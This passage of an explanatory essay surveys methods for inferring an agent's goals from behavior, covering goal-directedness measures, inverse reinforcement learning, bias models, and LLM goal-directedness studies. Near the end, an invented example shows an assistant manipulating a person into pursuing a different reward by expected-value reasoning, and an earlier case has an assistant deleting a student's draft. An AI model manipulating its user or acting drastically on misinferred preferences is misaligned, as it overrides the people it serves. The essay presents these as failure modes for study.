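The likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximize u would have chosen this pattern. The prior is a simplicity prior.

Suppose 20 cells have two states each, giving about a million possible patterns. Under a constant utility function all patterns are equally good, so each has a likelihood of 2^−20. If only 32 patterns serve some other utility function well, each of those has a likelihood of about 2^−5. The second function then explains such a pattern better if its description is fewer than 15 bits longer than that of the constant function. A utility function therefore scores poorly if almost any pattern satisfies it, because the likelihood is low, or if it needs a long description to fit the observed pattern, because its prior is low. Oesterheld gives the example of entropy, which rises whether or not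 a particular object is present, so its rise is weak evidence of what the object wants.

All the probabilities for one pattern add up to 1, so even a stone must have some utility function. Oesterheld expects meaningless patterns to have mostly constant utility functions, which make no difference to any moral decision. He ran no experiments. The formula is uncomputable, and the likelihood depends on what a rational choice is, which is unsettled.

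### Measuring fit and leaving out length

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that can be computed for small problems. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the improvement in prediction from assuming that a system pursues a utility function U:

MEG = highest average of [log P(actions | U, β) − log P(actions | random choice)]

A softmax planner with an entropy bonus gives P(actions | U, β). The observer picks the value of β (the confidence parameter called c earlier) that best predicts the actions, so the scale of U has no effect.

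In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best value of β predicts this rate exactly, and MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β may be negative.

MEG is a difference in fit and does not penalize the length of the utility function U. If U may depend on actions, every deterministic policy reaches the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting the observer choose which variables U may depend on, such as states but not actions. The score then depends on this choice, so they advise reading it as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. They mention a complexity penalty only as an alternative.

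They tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes pushed the agent toward it. They calculated the score for the real reward, then used a small neural network to search for the best-scoring utility function over states. The table shows bits per episode.

| Policy | Real reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal region of length 1 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
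| Optimal, goal region of length 2 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 3 | 24.2 | 48.5 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 4 | 27.3 | 51.1 |
| 10% random moves | 3.5 | 37.7 |
| 50% random moves | 0.3 | 4.2 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is generally weaker evidence of a goal. The best utility function found still scored high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the region, and a narrower goal explains that behavior better than the real goal does.

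The row with 10% random moves is more worrying. A utility function other than the real reward predicted the behavior better by 34 bits per episode, probably because softmax planners seldom make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while these random moves were as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. At 34 bits per episode, the better fit would soon outweigh even a large penalty for the false utility's length.

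MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate variables, its behavior is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. For instance, if a person's work can affect their retirement only through money, we can't tell from the work alone that they want the retirement more than the money. This limits what we can infer about an agent's ultimate goal from any high score.

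Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the length penalty with sparsity. They compare the probability of getting a policy by optimizing a random reward function with the probability of drawing that policy at random. Sparse rewards, which are near zero in most states, indicate a stronger, more far-sighted goal. In random environments with 10 states, the best clue that a policy had come from a reward was that it seldom stayed in place. They also trained a classifier to tell whether a language model's fine-tuning had scored one token per text or every token. The classifier worked on a second dataset, but how often a model receives feedback in training is only loosely related to whether it has a goal.

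### A policy that always takes the same action

A policy can have a short description without seeming purposeful. One that always takes action A, for example, has about the shortest description a policy can have, but nothing about it seems purposeful. Some researchers have suggested that a short description is a sign of purpose, since most lookup tables can't be compressed, but this policy is a counterexample.

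Measures based on a difference in length handle simple behavior well. If the behavior takes only a few bits to describe, no goal can be much shorter than that description, so the telos is at most a small constant. Kosoy's g must also be small, because the policy itself is one of the policies that do at least as well as it does.

MEG can give the opposite result. Suppose the walker goes east from every cell, and cells farther east have higher utility. Until the walker reaches the edge, going east is always the single best move, so each move contributes nearly 2 bits, the maximum with four actions. Restricting the utility to states doesn't change this, because "be as far east as possible" is a goal about states.

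An experiment could settle whether the walker has a goal. If someone swaps the controls so that the action for east moves the walker west, a walker that wants to be in the east will switch actions, while one that follows a fixed rule will not. *Discovering Agents* defines agents by this kind of adaptation. Its example of something that doesn't qualify is a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, because the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Compression gives the same answer if the record includes moves from before and after the swap. If the walker keeps choosing A, "always A" still takes only a few bits, while the goal of being in the east now predicts the wrong moves.

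### The wasp in the sugar water

A wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and drowns. The essay *Goal-directedness* points out that a wish to be trapped explains this behavior better than a wish for sugar does, because a wasp that wanted to bring sugar home and knew what the trap was would stay away. The same reasoning suggests that a weak chess player who usually loses is trying to lose.

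Under the walker's noise model, encoding ten steps toward the trap takes 53.2 bits if the wasp wants sugar and understands traps, because every step is then a slip, but only 1.1 bits if it wants to be trapped. A length penalty wouldn't rule out the second hypothesis, since "reach the trap" is as short as "reach the sugar".

The essay's remedy is to describe what the agent believes as well as what it wants. In this account, the wasp wants sugar but overestimates its chance of getting out. On the grid, naming one cell that the wasp wrongly thinks it can leave takes 6.64 bits and shortens the sugar explanation from 53.2 bits to about 7.8. Explaining this one flight by a wish to be trapped still takes fewer bits. But a wasp also visits flowers and returns to its nest, and two steps that only the sugar explanation predicts save it 10.42 bits, which makes it the shorter explanation.

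More observations don't rule out every rival explanation, however. As with the forgotten shortcut, an exception clause in the reward (the wasp wants sugar and also likes this particular trap) takes about as many bits as the false belief. The essay conjectures that the problem is general. An explanation may include a goal, false beliefs, limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning, and making any one of these complicated enough can account for any behavior while the others stay simple. For goals, this is the familiar result about degenerate rewards, and for reasoning it is close to Armstrong's result about planners. The conjecture is unproved for false beliefs and limited knowledge. If it holds, allowing for false beliefs lets us explain the wasp's behavior by a desire for sugar, but it also adds another part of the explanation that can be made complicated enough to fit any behavior.

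### Goals and beliefs in language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, and they too have had to separate goals from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures for confusing the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

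A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it fails the task. The researchers estimate those abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate the height of a single block, then simulate how tall its towers would be at that accuracy.

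All eight models, current in early 2025, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most built worse towers than they could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The formula takes the goal from the instructions and doesn't compare it with other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, in which case skipping measurements could serve a second goal instead of showing a weak commitment to the first. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing their fit and length, which the formula doesn't do.

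Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behavior. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids with walls. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. An observer could treat these moves as noise or add a term for keys to the inferred reward. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

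They then trained a separate small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction placed the model and the goal roughly in the right positions but was vague about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. This supports the kind of explanation that the wasp's behavior required, in which the agent pursues its goal with a faulty map.

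The evidence has weaknesses. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves often shorten the route. The reconstructed grids also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real ones did, and changing the model's internal activity at a single layer didn't reliably change its moves. But Arghal and colleagues inferred the faulty map from something other than the mistakes it was meant to explain, which an observer who has only the wasp's flight path can't do.

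## Which further assumptions break the remaining ties?

Several reward hypotheses can remain tied after an observer compares their description length and fit. Two rewards may imply the same behavior in the only environment the observer has seen. A person who successfully pursues R makes the same moves as one who pursues −R and always fails, and as one who follows a routine and wants nothing. A walker who never takes a shortcut may dislike it or have forgotten it. To break these ties, the observer can change the environment, restrict the planner, assume something about the person's values, or look inside the agent.

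### More than one environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity of rewards into two kinds. One is representational ambiguity, which covers differences that no environment can reveal. These include shifting and rescaling, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states mean the same as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The constant reward also falls under this kind, and it fits any behavior in every environment.

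Experimental ambiguity covers rewards that imply the same behavior in the environments seen so far but not in all environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to cell x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on a cell y along the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, it also values y.

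If the agent is perfectly rational and its reward depends only on the state, an observer who can design any environment can remove the experimental ambiguity quickly. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which state it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
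2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Binary search on the odds finds the point where the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the walker's 100-cell grid, this takes 7 environments to find the best cell, 7 to find the worst, and 6 more to measure every other cell to within 0.01.

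Few observers can change the world that freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had a largest error of more than 5 on any cell. After 25 mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining rewards as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. No maze can eliminate the zero reward. Amin and Singh avoided selecting it by using a version of Ng and Russell's margin rule, but their method began to select it anyway when they raised the penalty weight λ to about 1.

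This approach depends on the agent being rational. An agent that always picks the worse option will stay in the worse state of each pair, so the procedure will invert its values, putting the best cell at 0 and the worst at 1. Testing the agent in more environments can't expose the error, because in each one it behaves exactly as a rational agent with the opposite reward would. Similarly, more mazes can't rule out an indifferent planner that has a routine for every maze. If the walker never takes shortcuts in any maze, more mazes also can't show whether it dislikes them or overlooks them.

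### Models of particular biases

Restricting the planner breaks some of these ties. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 0.2, $110 tomorrow is worth $91.67 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28 today and $100 in 30 days only $14.29, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30.

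A naive discounter doesn't foresee their own changes of mind, while a sophisticated one does. On the way to a vegetarian café, the naive person takes the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

In one test, the same person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long route to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because avoiding temptation explains the long route. Of 50 people who judged the same three episodes, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is hard to distinguish from an even split.

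All the agents in this model try to get what they want, which excludes the sign-reversed pair and the indifferent planner from the start. Some behavior can still be explained either by what the agent wants or by a mistake. Someone who walks past one donut shop and eats at another may have given in to temptation, may not have known that the first shop was open, or may like the second one better. In the model, temptation scored lower than the other two explanations. Temptation explains the behavior only if the café is slightly better than the donuts, so averaging over all possible utilities lowers its score, as it did for the flexible class of rewards.

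Assuming the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

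On the other hand, an observer who models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalizes this approach. The analyst fixes some features of the agent, called normative, and estimates others, called descriptive, from behavior. The descriptive features can include optimism and biased belief updating. The framework makes the analyst's choice of what to fix explicit, but behavior still doesn't determine that choice. If the analyst fixes the walker's reward as reaching the goal, missing the shortcut has to be a mistake,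 but if the analyst instead fixes the planner as rational and well informed, the walker must have wanted to miss it.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a maze and a reward and returning a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes, and added one of two further assumptions:

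- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns how the person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The observer then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- **The person is nearly rational.** The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. The observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

They tested both on 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes. One person was optimal, five had different biases, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant would earn by planning optimally with the inferred reward.

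| How the observer models the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Assumes the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method in the last row used only fit and a mild penalty on the network's weights, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet it best predicted what people would do after the walls moved. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-optimal start. A penalty on weights is a crude substitute for description length, but the result illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that good predictions don't guarantee a good reward.

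The neural network also introduced errors. For the optimal person, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. But the exact planner assumed an optimal person and recovered only 8.7% when the person followed the softmax rule. For the biased people with no added noise, it recovered between 87.5% and 98.9%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works for these people because they usually still reach the best cell, and finding that cell is nearly all the assistant needs. Biases would probably matter more in harder tasks.

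Known rewards break the tie between R and −R, because a planner that minimizes reward would fail on the known tasks. They can also separate wishes from mistakes, if the person makes the same mistakes in those tasks. But the observer has to learn the known rewards from some other source, and people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. Assuming near-rationality requires no known rewards and excludes the reversed sign. It doesn't settle whether the missed shortcut reflects a wish or a mistake, since a nearly rational person can have a few unusual wishes or a few small faults.

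### Limits on how much people lose

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) doesn't model the planner. For each person, the observer states an upper limit on how far their behavior falls short of the best possible, then keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it.

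Kim and colleagues prove that the observer can learn what an optimal person's behavior would reveal, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal. The result requires that, for every badly wrong reward, the data include someone whose stated limit is nearly exact and whose behavior would exceed that limit if the reward were true. They also construct cases in which softmax and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount, even though the bound on their own method's error can be arbitrarily small.

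Suppose that each of the walker's 15 habits would be equally serious if it were a mistake, and that the stated limit allows at most five mistakes. Of the 32,768 ways to sort the habits into wishes and mistakes, 4,944 remain. The limit doesn't determine which habits are mistakes. A second person who takes the shortcuts could help, but only if both people want the same things.

The stated limits also have to be correct. Limits that are too generous exclude very few rewards, and limits that are too strict exclude the true one. The observer may not notice that the limits are too strict, because a constant reward satisfies every limit and so the set of remaining rewards never becomes empty.

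Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, describes how economists estimate a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. They assume people choose optimally given all three, and they attribute apparent errors to private reasons the observer can't see. A false belief about where a path leads could then explain the missed shortcut, but carelessness couldn't. Under the usual assumptions, private reasons give the same choice probabilities as softmax mistakes, so this tie remains too, even though an assistant should correct a mistake and respect a private reason.

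### Assumptions about values

All these restrictions on the planner rest on normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rely on such assumptions too. People often agree about who is being irrational, and they must share some further assumptions to do so, because behavior and simplicity alone can't determine the answer.

An appendix to their paper gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house and must either call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two rewards are opposites in this hand, and both explain her call. If an assistant knew that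 Bob held the tens, it should tell Alice to fold in the first case and to call in the second.

Watching Alice call can't change the relative probability of the two explanations, although they recommend opposite actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, but a commenter on the essay noted that even in physics, someone who cared about the invisible angels might act differently if they believed the angels existed.

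A wrong hypothesis can be harmful even if the observer considers it improbable. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can manipulate a person into pursuing a different reward. One hypothesis is that the person's wishes stay the same and the assistant has overridden them, and another is that the manipulated person really wants what they now pursue. Both hypotheses predict the same behavior before and after the manipulation.

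Suppose, in an invented example, that the assistant gives the second hypothesis a probability of only 5%. Without interference, the person gets an average reward of 0.2 per step. The assistant could manipulate them into an easy pursuit that yields 1 per step under the new reward and 0.17 under the original one. The expected reward from manipulation is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.17 = 0.21 per step, which is more than 0.2, so the assistant manipulates the person. Preventing this requires a normative assumption strong enough to make the second hypothesis nearly impossible.

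*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how many assumptions an observer needs. On the optimistic view, a few labeled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, are enough to teach an algorithm roughly what preferences, beliefs and biases are, and it can then learn much more from psychology papers and fiction.

On the pessimistic view, the categories are too entangled to learn from a few labels. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias, and moral ideas about purity draw on part of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm trained on a few labels would make large errors outside its examples. Written sources wouldn't correct these errors, because without the right categories the algorithm would treat a psychology paper as one more piece of human behavior to predict. Making the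 algorithm more intelligent wouldn't help, because it would still lack information about how to draw the categories.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so differences between the two can point to a bias. If the walker approves of the shortcut when someone points it out on a map, the walker has probably forgotten it. This method assumes the person's values are the same in both settings, and it can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally. The commenter expected the method to reduce the number of labels needed but not remove the need for them.

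### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could discover Alice's motive by reading the program she runs. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 0.5 would indicate that she wants to win money. One that estimates her chance from Bob's behavior and calls if that chance is below 0.5 would indicate that she wants to lose to Bob.

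Access to the program also changes what the observer can measure. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the shortest program, whether or not the agent runs it. Suppose two robots make identical moves on the 100-by-100 grid. One stores the goal and calculates its route, while the other looks up each move in a table. With the program lengths assumed earlier, the shortest reasonable explanation of either robot's moves is a rational planner and a goal, which together take 313 bits.

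A penalty on the mechanism that actually runs would distinguish the two robots, because the second robot's 20,000-bit table would count in full even though a short program could regenerate it. The robots would behave differently if someone built a wall, since only the first can plan a way around it. On the 10-by-10 grid, however, a table is shorter than the planner, so an observer who picks the shortest program would infer a table even if the robot plans its routes.

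Inspecting an agent's memory can break ties between hypotheses that fit its behavior equally well. Suppose a walker doesn't take a shortcut. If the map in the walker's memory lacks the shortcut, the walker has probably forgotten it. If the map includes the shortcut but assigns it a low value, the walker probably dislikes it.

The observer still has to know which part is the map and which is the value. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

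The poker example supports this guess. Alice's programs are easy to interpret because their variables have names. Without the names, the second program only calculates a number from Bob's behavior and calls if the number is below 0.5. Alice wants to lose if that number is her own chance of winning, and to win if it is Bob's. Tracing what changes the number would show that it concerns Bob, but might not show whose chance of winning it is.

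Inspecting the walker's brain may likewise fail to rule out the reversed sign. If the brain always chooses the option with the highest stored number, the observer can interpret the same mechanism as a rational walker maximizing value or a perverse one maximizing cost. The observer can add assumptions about the parts, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but these don't come from the mechanism either.

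### What one answer can settle

Suppose the walker always goes to the same goal cell, and that next to the grid there is a locked room that the walker has never entered. The observer considers four hypotheses, all of which predict the same moves:

| Reward | Planner | Honest answer to "goal or starting cell?" | What an assistant with a key would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the goal | Rational | Goal | Help the walker reach the goal |
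| −1 for the goal | Sign-reversed | Starting cell | Keep the walker away from the goal |
| 1 for the goal, 2 for the room | Rational | Goal | Unlock the room |
| −1 for the goal, −2 for the room | Sign-reversed | Starting cell | Keep the walker away from both |

If the four hypotheses are equally probable, the observer needs 2 bits of information to identify the right one. The observer asks whether the walker would rather be at the goal or the starting cell, and the walker says "the goal". If the answer is honest, it provides one bit and eliminates both sign-reversed hypotheses, but it provides no information about the room.

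The assumption of honesty is essential, because a walker whose sign-reversed planner also controlled its speech would give the same answer but have the opposite reward. The observer doesn't have to be certain that the answer is honest. As in the earlier average of R and −R, the assistant still helps the walker reach the goal if the answer is more likely to be honest than not, but if the walker was lying, this is the worst thing the assistant can do.

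A simplicity prior favors the reward that leaves out the room because it is shorter, but nothing the walker does while the door is locked can confirm that choice. Unlocking the door is the kind of experiment that Amin and Singh recommend, and a single walk would then show whether the room matters. The observer still needs the walker's answer to interpret that walk, because a walker who enters the room might want to be there or might be trying and failing to stay out. Neither the answer nor the open door shows whether the walker has forgotten the shortcut. The observer would have to ask about that separately, and then about each of the other 14 habits.
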